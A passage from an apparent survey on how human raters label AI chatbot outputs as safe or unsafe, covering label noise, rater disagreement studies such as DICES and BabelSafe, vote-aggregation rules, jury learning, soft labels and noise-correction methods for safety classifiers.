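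The guarantee assumes that the true rule is among the candidates and that the labels are never wrong. Bennett and colleagues call the first assumption a major limitation, but the second is just as important. Suppose a cleaning robot is learning how close it can safely get to a staircase, and the true cut-off is 30 cm. It has learned that 20 cm is unsafe and 80 cm is safe, so it considers every cut-off in between. The owner then mistakenly labels 25 cm as safe, and the robot discards every cut-off above 25 cm, including the true one. All the remaining candidates agree that 25 to 30 cm is safe, so the robot drives there and never asks about it.

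The labels will not reveal the mistake if the robot asks one question at a time, because it asks only where the candidates disagree, so either answer fits at least one of them. SABRE collects labels in batches, so the labels can contradict each other. If the owner labels 25 cm as safe and 28 cm as unsafe in the same batch, no candidate fits both. Taken literally, the rule then permits every action, because no candidate remains that would classify an action as unsafe.

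A person with a miss rate of 0.20 who is asked about ten unsafe actions has an 89% chance of missing at least one. Asking three people and treating an action as unsafe if any of them objects reduces this chance to 8%, provided their mistakes are independent. It also triples the false alarms, which in SABRE permanently rule out useful actions.

### Are cost ratios arbitrary?

Every threshold implies some ratio between the harm of a miss and the harm of a false alarm. This is the usual reply to the objection that nobody can show that missing a plan for theft is 10 times as bad as refusing a recipe, or 99 times. Using a threshold $t$ on calibrated probabilities means treating a miss as $(1-t)/t$ times as bad as a false alarm, so the common default of 0.5 treats them as equal. Flores and colleagues and Provost and Fawcett point out that choosing a classifier by its accuracy also treats them as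 equal. Chowdhury and Tanvir model analysts who act on an alert only if its score is at least 0.7. If those scores were calibrated, the analysts would be treating a false alarm as 2.3 times as bad as a missed attack, which few of them would defend.

A cap on the miss rate also implies how many extra false alarms a developer will accept to prevent one miss, and that number changes with the base rate. When 2% of answers are unsafe, a developer who chooses classifier B over A to meet a 5% cap accepts 29 extra false alarms for each miss prevented. If only 0.2% are unsafe, the same choice adds 299 false alarms for each miss prevented.

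The reply shows that developers can't avoid choosing a ratio, but not which ratio they should choose. No single ratio is plausible for both an insult and a mass poisoning. If the model also predicted how severe the harm would be, a developer could use a ratio of 10 for minor harms and 1,000 for severe ones, which give thresholds of 0.091 and 0.001. But ordinary labels are too noisy for the lower threshold. With μ = 0.20 and ν = 0.01, the corrected threshold for severe harm is 0.0108, only 0.0008 above the score of a perfectly safe answer.

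## Annotation studies of how often raters disagree

To correct a threshold for label noise, a developer has to know how often raters make mistakes, and the usual evidence for this is how often they disagree. Most safety datasets provide little evidence of disagreement, because their creators collect only three to five labels per item and often publish just the majority vote. In a few studies, researchers have collected far more labels per item.

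### The DICES conversations

*DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) presents two sets of short conversations, 1,340 in total, in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe answer. Later studies of disagreement have reused these conversations.

| | DICES-990 | DICES-350 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 990 | 350 |
| Raters recruited | 173 (93 in India, 80 in the US) | 123 (all in the US) |
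| Raters removed for poor work | 13 | 19 |
| Ratings per conversation | 60–70 | 104 after removals |
| Who rated what | Each rater saw a subset | Every rater saw every conversation |
| Safety questions | 24 | 16 |

Raters judged the chatbot's last reply. They first said whether the conversation made sense, then answered "yes", "no" or "unsure" to questions about harmful content, unfair bias, misinformation, political affiliation and breaches of policy, such as promoting a brand. Any "yes" to these questions made the rater's overall verdict unsafe. If there was no "yes", any "unsure" made the verdict unsure. Of the 36,400 overall verdicts in DICES-350, just over 60% were safe, 33% unsafe and 6% unsure.

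Combining answers this way turns a low error rate per question into a much higher one per conversation. If a rater wrongly answers "yes" to 1% of questions, and these errors are independent, the rater will label 15% of safe conversations unsafe when there are 16 questions and 21% when there are 24.

Some conversations divided the raters almost evenly. In one, which 61 of 104 raters called unsafe and 35 called safe, a user suggests looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot cheerfully says it will be there when the user returns. Two raters chosen at random would agree on this conversation only 46% of the time. A panel of five drawn at random from the 96 raters who gave a definite answer would call it safe by majority vote about one time in four.

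The published ratings probably understate disagreement somewhat. Homan and colleagues report that one reason the team suspected a rater of poor work was that the rater disagreed unusually often with the others. The team inspected each suspect's answers before removing anyone, but could still have removed some sincere dissenters.

*Whose View of Safety?* (2025) used a similar design for image generators, with many raters for each of 1,000 prompts. It also found that demographic groups differed in what they considered harmful, and that the differences depended on context.

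### Strict and lenient raters

Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2024), in *Intersectionality in AI Safety*, analysed all 101,286 DICES ratings with a Bayesian multilevel model. The model gives each rating a hidden score,

$$\text{score}_{ij} = \gamma_j + \alpha_i + \beta x_i + \varepsilon_{ij},$$

where $\gamma_j$ is how unsafe conversation $j$ seems to raters in general, $\alpha_i$ is how strict rater $i$ is, $\beta x_i$ is the effect of the rater's demographic group and $\varepsilon_{ij}$ is a random remainder. A high score produces the verdict "unsafe", a low one "safe" and a narrow band between them "unsure".

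In a model without demographic terms, the conversation and the rater together explain 59% of the variation in scores. If the spreads reported in the 2023 version of the analysis are exponentiated, like the other values in the same table, the standard deviation is 0.89 for conversations and 0.85 for raters, compared with 1 for the remainder. Conversations would then account for about 32% of the variation, raters for 28% and the remainder for 40%, so knowing who gave a rating would be almost as informative as knowing which conversation it was about. The remainder includes both carelessness and individual raters' particular reactions to particular conversations, which the model can't separate.

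The clearest demographic interaction was between ethnicity and gender. Suppose a man has a 30% chance of calling a conversation unsafe. By the model's central estimates, an otherwise similar woman of the same ethnicity has a 37% chance if both are White, 57% if both are South Asian and 13% if both are East Asian. Under the model, there is a 99% probability that the East Asian interaction is negative and a 96% probability that the South Asian one is positive. Ethnicity had no clear effect by itself once the model included such interactions.

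Younger raters called more conversations unsafe. If a White rater from Generation Z has a 30% chance of calling a conversation unsafe, the estimates imply about a 13% chance for a similar rater from Generation X or older. One passage of the paper states the opposite, but its coefficients and discussion both indicate that younger raters were stricter. The age difference was probably smaller among East Asian raters.

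Groups also differed in how strongly they reacted to severe content. In the 2023 version, the chance that an Indigenous rater called a conversation unsafe rose from 20% when experts considered it benign to 53% when they considered it extreme. For White raters, it rose by only 11 percentage points. However, only ten raters were Indigenous. The paper also estimates that Indigenous raters with no more than a high-school education were 3.12 times as likely as White raters to report unsafe content. That estimate comes from a subset of the ten, and its 95% interval runs from 0.79 to 15.71, so it is weak evidence of any effect.

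Homan and colleagues conclude that demographics play "a powerful role" in raters' judgements. The demographic terms, together with a term for the stage of data collection, explain 28–30% of the variation by themselves. But including them and their interactions only reduces the standard deviation between individual raters from 0.85 to 0.81. This comparison is rough, partly because 44 raters did not report their ethnicity, but it suggests that people within a demographic group differ nearly as much as people in general.

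A small panel can therefore be unusually strict or lenient even if its demographics are balanced. If a third of all verdicts are "unsafe" and raters account for 28% of the variation, the share of conversations that a single rater calls unsafe has a standard deviation of about 20 percentage points. The standard deviation falls to about 9 points for the average of five raters and about 3 points for the average of 40. One five-rater panel might therefore call 16% of conversations unsafe and another 50%, and giving both panels more conversations would not bring them closer together.

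### Would comparisons reduce disagreement?

Researchers often collect comparative labels because they expect people to find it easier to judge which of two answers is safer than to judge whether one answer is safe. DICES has no comparative labels, but the multilevel model can be used to predict them roughly. A rater's strictness cancels out when they compare two conversations, but the random remainder does not, because each conversation has a different one.

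With the estimates above, two raters would agree on about 64% of yes-or-no labels and 65% of comparisons. Agreement expected by chance is 56% for the yes-or-no labels, a third of which are "unsafe", and 50% for the comparisons. Cohen's kappa would therefore be about 0.20 for the yes-or-no labels and 0.29 for the comparisons. On this model, comparisons carry more shared information, but raters would disagree on them almost as often as on yes-or-no labels.

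The prediction assumes that seeing two conversations side by side does not make either easier to judge. If it does, comparisons would do better than predicted. Testing the assumption requires the same raters to label the same items in both formats.

### Agreement when raters apply a rule

The DICES raters gave their own opinions, whereas most safety datasets ask raters to apply the developer's rule. For BeaverTails, Ji and colleagues worked with their annotators for two months, and agreement rose from 60–70% to 88–92%. This suggests that instruction can remove much of the initial disagreement, but accuracy may not have improved as much, because annotators can also learn their trainers' mistakes.

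In *BABELSAFE*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how well people agreed with labels from AI models. Their benchmark covers 13 language settings, with safety rules drawn from regional laws and policy documents. Five language models judged whether each item broke a given rule, and the benchmark includes only items on which at least four agreed. Ten people per language setting then used the same rules to judge 20 items of each of four types, giving 10,400 judgements of 1,040 items.

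| Type of item | Human judgements that matched the dataset's label |
|---|---|
| Simple requests | 88.1% |
| Requests in a professional or official style | 82.8% |
| Requests with added text meant to fool a guard classifier | 82.8% |
| Chatbot responses | 72.6% |
| Average | 81.6% |

Agreement was lowest on responses, probably because Zhao and colleagues designed them to be near the boundary between safe and unsafe. Agreement rose to 82.7% when they used the majority verdict of the ten people who rated each response and counted ties as failures.

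That improvement is smaller than it would be if people disagreed with the label independently of one another. If each person had an independent 72.6% chance of matching the label on every response, the majority would match it about 89% of the time. The shortfall suggests that disagreement was concentrated on certain responses, where most people rejected the models' label. The agreement figures do not show whether the people or the models were right about those responses.

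*Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies AI agents that operate phone apps, using a benchmark of 700 moments at which the agent's next action could be unsafe. In one example, a user asks for a song and the agent reaches a page that requires a paid subscription. Asking the user before paying is safe, and tapping the subscribe button is unsafe. Tapping somewhere irrelevant does no harm but doesn't show good judgement either, so the benchmark counts it as a third outcome.

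Two experts independently labelled a sample of the agents' outputs. They agreed on 86.1% of 158 representative outputs (kappa 0.781) and 85.0% of 40 borderline ones (kappa 0.748). Borderline cases are probably harder to label than this small gap suggests. With only 40 of them, the 95% interval for agreement runs from about 71% to 93%, so the study could easily have missed a substantial difference.

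### Why the figures cannot be ranked

The same raters can produce very different percentages depending on how common hazards are and what their labels are compared with, so these percentages alone don't show that phone actions are easier to judge than chatbot responses. The table below shows this variation for raters who make independent mistakes, with a miss rate μ of 0.20 and a false-alarm rate ν of 0.02.

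| | 5% of items unsafe | 50% of items unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| One rater's agreement with the true label | 97% | 89% |
| Two raters' agreement with each other | 95% | 82% |

BabelSafe's 72.6% measures how often individual annotators agreed with a reference label, while the phone study's 86.1% measures how often two experts agreed with each other. If BabelSafe's annotators matched the reference label equally often on every response and erred independently, any two of them would agree only about 60% of the time.

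Kappa also depends on the base rate, as it did for the examiners of dogs' eyes. The phone study's kappa is high partly because there were three outcomes and none was overwhelmingly common. If there had been only two outcomes and each expert had called 10% of outputs unsafe, the same rate of agreement would have given a kappa of 0.23.

The studies also chose their items differently. BabelSafe discarded items the AI models disagreed on, which probably removed many that people would have found ambiguous. DICES used conversations in which people had tried to cause trouble, and the phone study selected risky moments. None of these figures predicts how often raters would disagree about ordinary chatbot traffic, where most answers are plainly harmless.

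The raters' training also differed. BeaverTails annotators worked with the research team for two months, while BabelSafe recruited people online and gave them short instructions. A fair comparison would require the same kind of raters, with the same training, to label both sets of items. Without that, the most useful comparisons are within a study, such as BabelSafe's gap of 15.5 percentage points between simple requests and responses.

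### How many raters a reproducible result needs

Disagreement also makes it harder to tell whether one AI system is safer than another, because a new panel of raters might reverse the result. In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) used simulations based on existing ratings to estimate how many raters per item such a comparison needs.

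Each simulation draws items and raters at random from a real dataset to form a reference panel, then creates two imaginary models. Model A's answers come from a new draw of raters on the same items, so A is about as good as another human panel. Model B's answers come from a similar draw, but the simulation randomly changes 30% of them, so B is worse by design. After 1,000 repetitions, Pandita and colleagues test whether A's advantage over B is statistically significant (p < 0.05). They tried between 1 and 100 raters per item and between 100 and 50,000 total ratings.

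The next table compares DICES-350 with a dataset of social media comments labelled for toxicity. It shows the smallest total number of ratings that gave a significant result, and the number of raters per item that worked best with that total.

| Measure of a model's quality | DICES-350 | Toxicity comments |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy against the most common label | 40 raters per item, 5,000 ratings | 1 rater per item, 2,500 ratings |
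| Precision, averaged over labels | Never significant | 1 rater per item, 2,500 ratings |
| F1 (precision and recall combined), averaged over labels | 40 raters per item, 2,500 ratings | 1 rater per item, 1,000 ratings |
| Average error in the share of raters giving each label | 100 raters per item, 1,000 ratings | 20 raters per item, 1,000 ratings |

For DICES, the usual three to five raters are far too few. When the simulation changed only 20% of model B's answers, accuracy and precision never gave a significant result, even with 50,000 ratings. The measures that gave significant results all worked best with 100 raters per item, the largest number tested, so the ideal number could be higher.

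The toxicity results look more encouraging than they should because each comment had only a few raters, and a simulation that draws repeatedly from a few people can't reproduce the disagreement of a large population. When Pandita and colleagues reduced DICES to five raters, its results began to resemble those for toxicity. They suggest the small number of raters may explain the similarity. A developer with five labels per item could easily make the mistake of concluding that five are enough.

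The simulations also show why it matters to record which rater gave which label. A strict rater is strict on every item, so this error does not average out as the rater labels more items. Earlier methods treated the ratings of different items as independent. When Pandita and colleagues ignored raters' identities in DICES, the p-value for accuracy with 5,000 ratings fell from 0.045 to 0.019, which made the evidence look stronger than it was. The best number of raters for the last measure in the table also fell, from 100 to 40.

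However, 1,000 ratings with 100 raters per item cover only ten conversations. That is enough in the simulation because model B's mistakes are scattered at random. A real guard classifier might handle most hazards well but miss nearly every request for help with self-harm, and ten conversations might include no such request. A safety test therefore needs many items as well as many raters. If 2% of answers are harmful, certifying that a classifier misses at most 5% of them takes about 3,000 random answers. Having 40 people rate each answer would take 120,000 ratings.

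### When raters agree and miss the hazard

Large panels don't help if most raters overlook the same hazard. In DICES-350, a trust and safety expert also labelled every conversation, and five other experts checked each label. The experts' label differed from the crowd's majority vote on 34% of conversations. The experts said "unsafe" and the crowd said "safe" on 30% of conversations (about 105), and the reverse happened on 4% (about 14).

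Aroyo and colleagues aimed for a sample with roughly equal numbers of safe and unsafe conversations. If the experts labeled half the conversations unsafe and were right, the majority vote of a very large crowd missed about 60% of the unsafe ones.

The experts may not have been right every time. They also write the guidelines for raters, so they may have applied company rules, such as those on endorsing products, that ordinary people don't regard as matters of safety. In those cases neither group had missed anything, because they were using different standards. The votes would look the same whether one group missed something or the two used different standards, so deciding which happened in a given conversation requires examining its content and possible consequences.

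The choice of reference label can therefore decide which classifier appears safer. A classifier that reproduced the experts' labels exactly would be only 66% accurate against the crowd's majority vote, while one that copied the majority vote would be 100% accurate. With enough raters, a significance test would reliably favour the second classifier, even if all 105 of those conversations were dangerous.

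## Annotation studies of why raters disagree and how their votes are combined

*Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* distinguishes three reasons why raters disagree. A majority vote treats them all alike, but they need different remedies. Some raters do the task wrongly, for instance by judging the user's question when the instructions ask about the chatbot's answer. Better training and quality control can fix that. Some rules are unclear. For example, a ban on "offensive language" does not settle whether a history lesson may quote a slur, so the developer should rewrite it. Other raters understand the rule but hold different values, so the developer has to decide whose values count.

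According to the paper, unclear rules and differing values are often hard to separate as causes of disagreement. One example is the policy that an AI should "encourage freedom, equality, and a sense of brotherhood". The wording is vague, but nobody could make it precise without choosing between people's different ideas of freedom and equality.

In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked three psychiatrists to score 360 chatbot responses to invented mental-health messages on eight five-point scales. The psychiatrists first had a 90-minute session to align their standards. One scale covered how clearly a response acknowledged the limits of an AI. Of the 170 responses that psychiatrist A scored 4 on this scale, psychiatrist C scored 163 as 2. In interviews, C reported giving high scores only to responses that explicitly reminded the user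 that they came from an AI and not a professional. A was satisfied if the response did not claim to be therapy and suggested professional help.

One more sentence in the scoring guide, stating whether the reminder was required, would probably have brought the scores much closer together, although Jafari and colleagues call the disagreement a conflict of values that better measurement cannot resolve. The psychiatrists would still have disagreed about what a chatbot ought to do, and whoever wrote the sentence would have decided for them which standard to score by. Averaging the scores does not avoid that decision, because the average of 4 and 2 matches neither psychiatrist's standard.

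### Inferring a rater's rule from labels

Asking raters to explain every label is expensive, and people often cannot report accurately how they reached a decision. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* therefore introduces Annotator Policy Models, which infer each rater's rule from the labels alone.

The method starts with a list of 483 concepts. To build it, the language model GPT-4o picks out safety-relevant words and phrases from BeaverTails, and further steps merge similar ones, so that "bullets" and "gunpowder" become "ammunition". A second model then marks which concepts appear in each item, about ten on average. The concepts record only what the text mentions, such as a weapon, while each rater's model captures whether that rater objects.

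One version gives each concept a weight. If $z_j$ is 1 when concept $j$ is present and 0 otherwise, the predicted probability that rater $k$ says "unsafe" is

$$\sigma\Big(b_k+\sum_j w_{kj}z_j\Big), \qquad w_{kj}\ge 0.$$

Suppose a rater has a starting value $b_k$ of −2, a weight of 1.5 for theft and a weight of 2.5 for evading detection. This rater has a 12% chance of labeling an answer "unsafe" if it mentions neither, 38% if it mentions only theft, and 88% for the grocery-store plan, which has both. The other version learns rules joined by "or", each a list of concepts joined by "and". It might predict "unsafe" if an answer mentions theft *and* the chatbot complies, *or* if the answer contains a threat.

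Both versions treat an item as safe unless some concept counts against it. This prevents absurd rules, such as calling a text unsafe because it does not mention food, but it also means that no concept can count in an item's favour. The scheme can therefore represent a rater who accepts weapons in history lessons only if the list has a concept for what makes other mentions of weapons objectionable, such as instructions for using them.

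The paper first tested the method on labels from five AI models, using the drugs and weapons items in BeaverTails and a second dataset, WildGuardMix.

| | BeaverTails | WildGuardMix |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the weighted version | 73–82% | 74–79% |
| Accuracy of the and/or version | 71–83% | 76–80% |
| Share of a rater's "unsafe" labels that the and/or version predicted | 47–78% | 48–62% |

Accuracy on the datasets' original labels was 90–91% for BeaverTails and 76–77% for WildGuardMix. The paper's summary gives an accuracy above 80%, but this is true for only three of the five AI raters, and only on BeaverTails. The last row matters more for safety, because a model that predicts half of a rater's "unsafe" labels misses much of what that rater objects to.

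In a controlled test, GPT-4o labelled items twice, first instructed to treat weapons as safe and then to treat drugs as safe. The concepts unique to the first inferred rule all concerned drugs, and those unique to the second all concerned weapons. This is a good check that the method works, though real raters seldom differ so sharply.

A harder test examined whether the inferred concepts caused the verdicts. GPT-4o edited items that a rater had called unsafe, changing as little as possible to remove the concepts in the inferred rule, and the rater then labelled the edited text. Many verdicts changed to "safe", and the inferred rule matched the rater's new verdict on most edited items. But some edits only added a note that the text was fictional. Others made dangerous instructions vaguer, which could change a verdict whether or not the inferred rule was right.

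Any two of the five AI raters gave conflicting labels to 10–20% of BeaverTails items, even when both came from the same family of models. The dataset has no detailed guidelines, so the raters probably disagreed partly because they had to interpret "safe" and "unsafe" themselves. These figures don't measure disagreement among people, which is probably greater, according to the paper.

### Rules inferred from human ratings

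The paper then applied the method to the 350 DICES conversations that every rater had labelled, and compared each rater's inferred rule with one learned from the safety experts' labels. Besides the raters who mistakenly judged the whole conversation, it found two groups whose objections pointed to gaps in the instructions. One group objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of rejecting a harmful remark. The other objected when the chatbot asked a follow-up question about a harmful topic, because this invited the user to continue.

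Ratings also differed between demographic groups. In one conversation, a user argued that the Earth is flat, and the chatbot replied kindly, then asked whether the user had seen Mount Everest. Millennials tended to call this unsafe, while older raters were more likely to accept it. In another, raters with a college education objected to a suggestion to drink tea for a cough, but raters with less education did not.

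These are useful leads for revising the instructions, but they are weak evidence about generations or education because each example describes a single conversation. The analysis also includes the raters whom Aroyo and colleagues had removed for poor work, so it may overstate how common mistakes are. The method shows which features a rater objects to, but not why. Someone who rejects follow-up questions may fear that they encourage the user, or may have misread the task.

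### What the crowd and the experts each noticed

*All that Agrees Is Not Gold* (Wang, Díaz and colleagues, 2023) examined the reasons that 104 crowd raters and experts gave for their safety labels on conversations. The experts labelled half of the conversations unsafe, far more than the crowd's majority vote did.

The experts cited bias far more often than the crowd did. For bias about inherited attributes, such as race, the rates were 24.6% for the experts and 11.6% for the crowd. For bias about gender or sexuality, they were 11.5% and 2.8%. In one conversation, a user asks why Asian people are "so scrawny", and the chatbot says it may not be the best one to ask and asks why the user wants to know. The experts called the reply unsafe, but 70 of the 104 crowd raters called it safe.

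The crowd more often cited harmful advice and replies in which the chatbot accepted abuse from the user. Some raters also recognised dangers that others in the crowd missed. The experts and most of the crowd called the chatbot's cheerful reply about "the lynching tree" unsafe. Among Black raters, 71% did so, compared with 44% of White raters, so a panel of only White raters would probably not have labelled it unsafe.

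In other conflicts, the experts and the crowd seem to apply different rules. The experts labelled a friendly chat about Fourth of July fireworks unsafe because fireworks are regulated goods. The two groups cited policy violations about equally often, but often in different conversations, with a correlation of only 0.39, compared with 0.66 for harmful content. Wang and colleagues conclude that both groups have expertise, the experts in the company's policies and the crowd in how people take remarks in everyday life.

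That description fits many cases, but the experts' standard was less clear than it suggests. According to the analysis of inferred rules, the experts labelled some deflections and follow-up questions safe. But they labelled the reply about Asian people unsafe, even though it both deflects and asks a follow-up question. Perhaps bias calls for a firmer response than other topics do. If so, the instructions should include this distinction, because a cost model trained on these labels would otherwise have to infer it from a few examples.

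### What raters wrote about AI-generated images

Written comments give more direct evidence of raters' reasons. *Just a strange pic* (Wang, Díaz and colleagues, 2025) analysed 5,372 comments from a study in which 637 people judged 1,000 AI-generated images made from deliberately provocative prompts. The form's main categories of harm were bias, violence and sexual content.

Many comments described reactions that did not fit the categories. Fear was the most common emotion, with 233 mentions, some about images that raters did not consider harmful. Raters also treated technical faults as harm, and one took a distorted face as a sign of pain. The instructions never specified whether a badly drawn face is unsafe. A cost model trained on such labels could learn to penalise poor drawing.

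Some raters judged the prompt although they were instructed to concentrate on the image, much as some DICES raters judged the user. One wrote that the image wasn't harmful "but the prompt definitely is". Others paid less attention to one harm when another was present, as when nudity distracted them from a stereotype in the same picture.

Five raters trained in a safety policy also labelled the same images. Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2024) report in *Insights on Disagreement Patterns in Multimodal Safety Perception across Diverse Rater Groups* that, for about a quarter of the images, most of the policy-trained raters chose safe but the larger pool chose unsafe. Most of this difference concerned bias. Conversely, the policy-trained raters flagged violence in many images that the larger pool considered harmless.

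The experts noticed more bias than the crowd in the chatbot conversations but less in the images, so it is doubtful that either group is generally better at recognising bias. Which group notices more depends on the policy, the material and the people.

The quarter is also not a miss rate for the policy-trained raters, because *Whose View of Safety?* deliberately favoured images on which those raters had been split. It also asked the larger pool how harmful each image was to themselves and to others, and used the higher score. People usually gave the higher score for others. On a scale from 0 to 4, White raters averaged 0.70 for themselves and 1.04 for others. Raters therefore answer different questions when an instruction does not specify whose safety is at stake.

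### Ten raters and two answers

Suppose a user asks what to give a baby with a cough, and a chatbot suggests warm tea with honey. Many people don't know that honey can cause botulism, a rare but serious illness, in babies. On a panel of ten raters, only a nurse and two of the three parents call the answer unsafe. The same ten then judge a harmless soup recipe, and one parent clicks "unsafe" by mistake.

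The other seven raters judged honey differently because they lacked a fact, which none of the three causes quite covers. They did the task properly, understood the rule and care about babies as much as the raters who disagreed with them. The remedy is to ask someone who knows. Until then, the verdict depends on how the developer combines the votes.

| Rule | Honey for a baby (3 flags) | Soup recipe (1 mistaken flag) |
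|---|---|---|
| Majority of all ten | Safe | Safe |
| Any flag | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| Quota of three flags | Unsafe | Safe |
| Majority of the three parents | Unsafe | Safe |
| Jury of 12 with 6 parents | Safe (4.9 votes expected) | Safe (2 votes) |
| Jury of 12 with 9 parents | Unsafe (6.4 votes expected) | Safe (3 votes) |
| Soft label | 0.3 | 0.1 |

Majority voting discards the three raters' warning, and the any-flag rule withholds the soup recipe from everyone because one rater flagged it by mistake. Requiring three flags gets both answers right, but requiring four would have discarded the warning.

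The quota matters most for subtle hazards. Suppose each of ten raters independently misses 70% of these hazards and wrongly flags 2% of safe answers.

| Flags needed out of ten | Subtle hazards missed | Safe answers flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 18% |
| 2 | 15% | 1.6% |
| 3 | 38% | 0.09% |
| 6 (majority) | 95% | Almost none |

If 2% of answers contain a subtle hazard, lowering the quota from two unsafe votes to one adds about 67 false alarms for each miss it prevents. That would make sense for advice that could kill someone but not for mild rudeness, so a developer could reasonably set different quotas for different harms.

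### Giving a group more say

Counting a group's votes separately can protect people whose concerns the majority overlooks. *Whose View of Safety?* simulated panels of five Black, five Latinx or five South Asian raters. Each panel was likely to flag 24 to 28 of the 450 bias images that panels of everyone else would pass. Pooling all the votes would hide many of these objections.

However, this only helps if the chosen group knows about the danger. Parents happened to know about honey, but if only the nurse had known, the parents' vote would have hidden the warning too. Giving the affected group the deciding vote also doesn't always make a system stricter. Wang and colleagues describe an image whose prompt involved a racial slur for Black people, which every Black rater called safe and every other rater called unsafe.

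Demographic groups are also a crude proxy for what people know or value. *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* (2026) cites earlier findings that individual rating habits and moral values predict safety labels better than demographics do. It still treats demographics as a useful proxy because measuring every rater's values is costly.

*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) lets the developer explicitly choose the mix of raters. The system learns from labels with the raters' identities attached to predict how each rater would judge a new item. The developer decides how many seats on the jury each group gets. The system then fills the seats at random with raters from those groups, predicts and averages their ratings, and repeats this for many juries. The verdict is the median of the juries' averages. The developer can also see how close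 a decision was and what change in the jury would have reversed it.

In a trial, 18 moderators of online communities composed juries to judge toxic comments. The share of non-White members on these juries was 2.9 times what the dataset implied, and the juries changed 14% of the classifications. The system's predictions of individual jurors' ratings were off by 0.62 points on average, compared with 1.05 for a standard model of the combined label. These results show that the choice of jury makes a practical difference, but they do not show that the changed verdicts prevented more harm.

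The votes in such a jury are also predictions, and the table assumes that they match each group's actual votes. In practice, the system would probably not predict the parent's slip on the soup recipe, because a slip does not fit that parent's usual pattern. For the same reason, it could miss the honey warning if the parents' earlier labels contained nothing similar.

### What a soft label measures

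A soft label keeps the share of raters who object instead of turning it into a verdict. For the honey answer, a cost model that gives a probability $p$ of "unsafe" would have the training loss

$$-0.3\log p-0.7\log(1-p),$$

which is lowest at $p=0.3$. This preserves the warning in the data, but someone still has to choose a threshold. At 0.5 the system passes the honey answer, as the majority did. If a miss is 10 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 0.091, and the system blocks both the honey answer and the soup recipe. It then behaves like the any-flag rule.

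That threshold was meant for the probability that an answer is unsafe, but a soft label of 0.3 is the share of raters who flagged the answer. The same share can correspond to very different probabilities. Suppose 5% of answers are unsafe, and raters err independently and each flag 2% of safe answers. If each rater misses 20% of hazards of this kind, an answer flagged by three of ten raters has about a 5% chance of being unsafe, because a real hazard would normally have drawn many more flags. If each rater misses 70% of them, the chance is 94%.

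When raters disagree because their values differ, there may be no true answer for the probability to estimate. If three people in ten find a joke about religion unacceptable, 0.3 is an accurate summary of their opinions, and more research would not turn it into 0 or 1. Like a yes-or-no label, the number also doesn't measure severity. Gordon and colleagues add that a share doesn't show who objected. A developer who stores only 0.3 can't later find out that two of the objectors were parents and the third was a nurse.

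Some evidence suggests that keeping disagreement improves training. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, collected ratings from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany, with about three raters for each chatbot response, and trained seven language models on the ratings combined in different ways. Training on every individual rating reduced toxicity roughly 53% more than training on majority votes. But it also used about three times as many ratings, which might explain part of the gain. The comparison measured only toxicity, so it does not show whether the models also withheld harmless answers more often.

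### Should a clear policy remove disagreement?

*Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) describes two ways to collect labels. In the descriptive approach, raters give their own opinions, and the dataset is treated as a survey of beliefs. In the prescriptive approach, raters apply one belief written in the guidelines, and departures from it are treated as errors. The paper recommends that dataset creators choose one approach and say which they chose.

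*On the Challenges of Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2023) assigns content moderation to the prescriptive approach, and there are good reasons to use it for a cost model too. A system must answer or decline to, and users are entitled to a rule that doesn't depend on which raters were working that day. A written rule also makes it possible to call a label wrong, which quality control and corrections for label noise require.

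The argument for keeping disagreement is that the people who write a rule also have blind spots. If only the policy-trained raters had judged the images, their agreement would have concealed the bias that others saw. Wang and colleagues argue that designers of labelling tasks should not try to eliminate subjectivity, and Jafari and colleagues recommend training methods that learn from experts' disagreement instead of averaging it away. This recommendation is harder to follow when a single limit has to apply to everyone. The psychiatrists' dispute is a reason to debate whether a chatbot must give the reminder, but a chatbot that gave it to only some users would satisfy neither A nor C.

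Open-ended opinions from a varied group are most useful while the developer is writing the rule, because objections can still change it. Once the rule is settled, raters should apply it, and the developer should keep their individual labels in case a pattern of dissent reveals another gap in the rule.

But raters can still make mistakes when a rule is clearly worded. A rule against advice that could injure a child is about as clear as a rule can be, and the seven raters who passed the honey answer would have agreed with it. Training the other three to match the majority would have raised agreement to 100%, but it would also have removed the only sign in the data that the answer was dangerous.

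## Simulated experiments with corrupted labels and safety margins

When all raters overlook the same danger, the mistake can't be detected from their labels alone. Simulations avoid this problem by starting with labels that are defined as true. Researchers flip some of these labels, run a method on the corrupted set and measure how much its output differs from the original labels. The more closely the artificial errors resemble human ones, the better the results apply to real annotation.

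### Noise that varies from item to item

Pan and colleagues tested their method, CleanRM, on PKU-SafeRLHF. They reduced the dataset's 0-to-3 severity grades to two classes and treated these as the true labels. They kept 5% of the training labels intact and corrupted the rest. They trained a model on the uncorrupted data and used its score for each item to set the chance of flipping that item's label, so labels were much less reliable for some kinds of answer than for others.

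CleanRM begins by training a network to estimate a miss rate μ(x) and a false-alarm rate ν(x) for every item. If $r$ is 1 for the label "unsafe" and 0 for "safe", running the relation between noisy and clean probabilities backwards gives a recovered label:

$$\hat r = \frac{r-\hat\nu(x)}{1-\hat\mu(x)-\hat\nu(x)}.$$

With estimated rates of μ = 0.30 and ν = 0.05, a flag becomes 1.46 and a "safe" label becomes −0.08. These values are right on average, though they look odd for a single item. Raters flag 70% of the truly unsafe items of this kind, so the average for those items is 0.7 × 1.46 − 0.3 × 0.08 ≈ 1. The average for truly safe items is 0.

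The network learns its rates by comparing the recovered labels with the 5% of clean ones, using optimal transport. This method measures how far apart two collections are by finding the smallest total distance needed to move one onto the other. Here, the distance between a noisy item and a clean one is greater if their labels differ or their texts are dissimilar, and training adjusts the rates to reduce the total distance.

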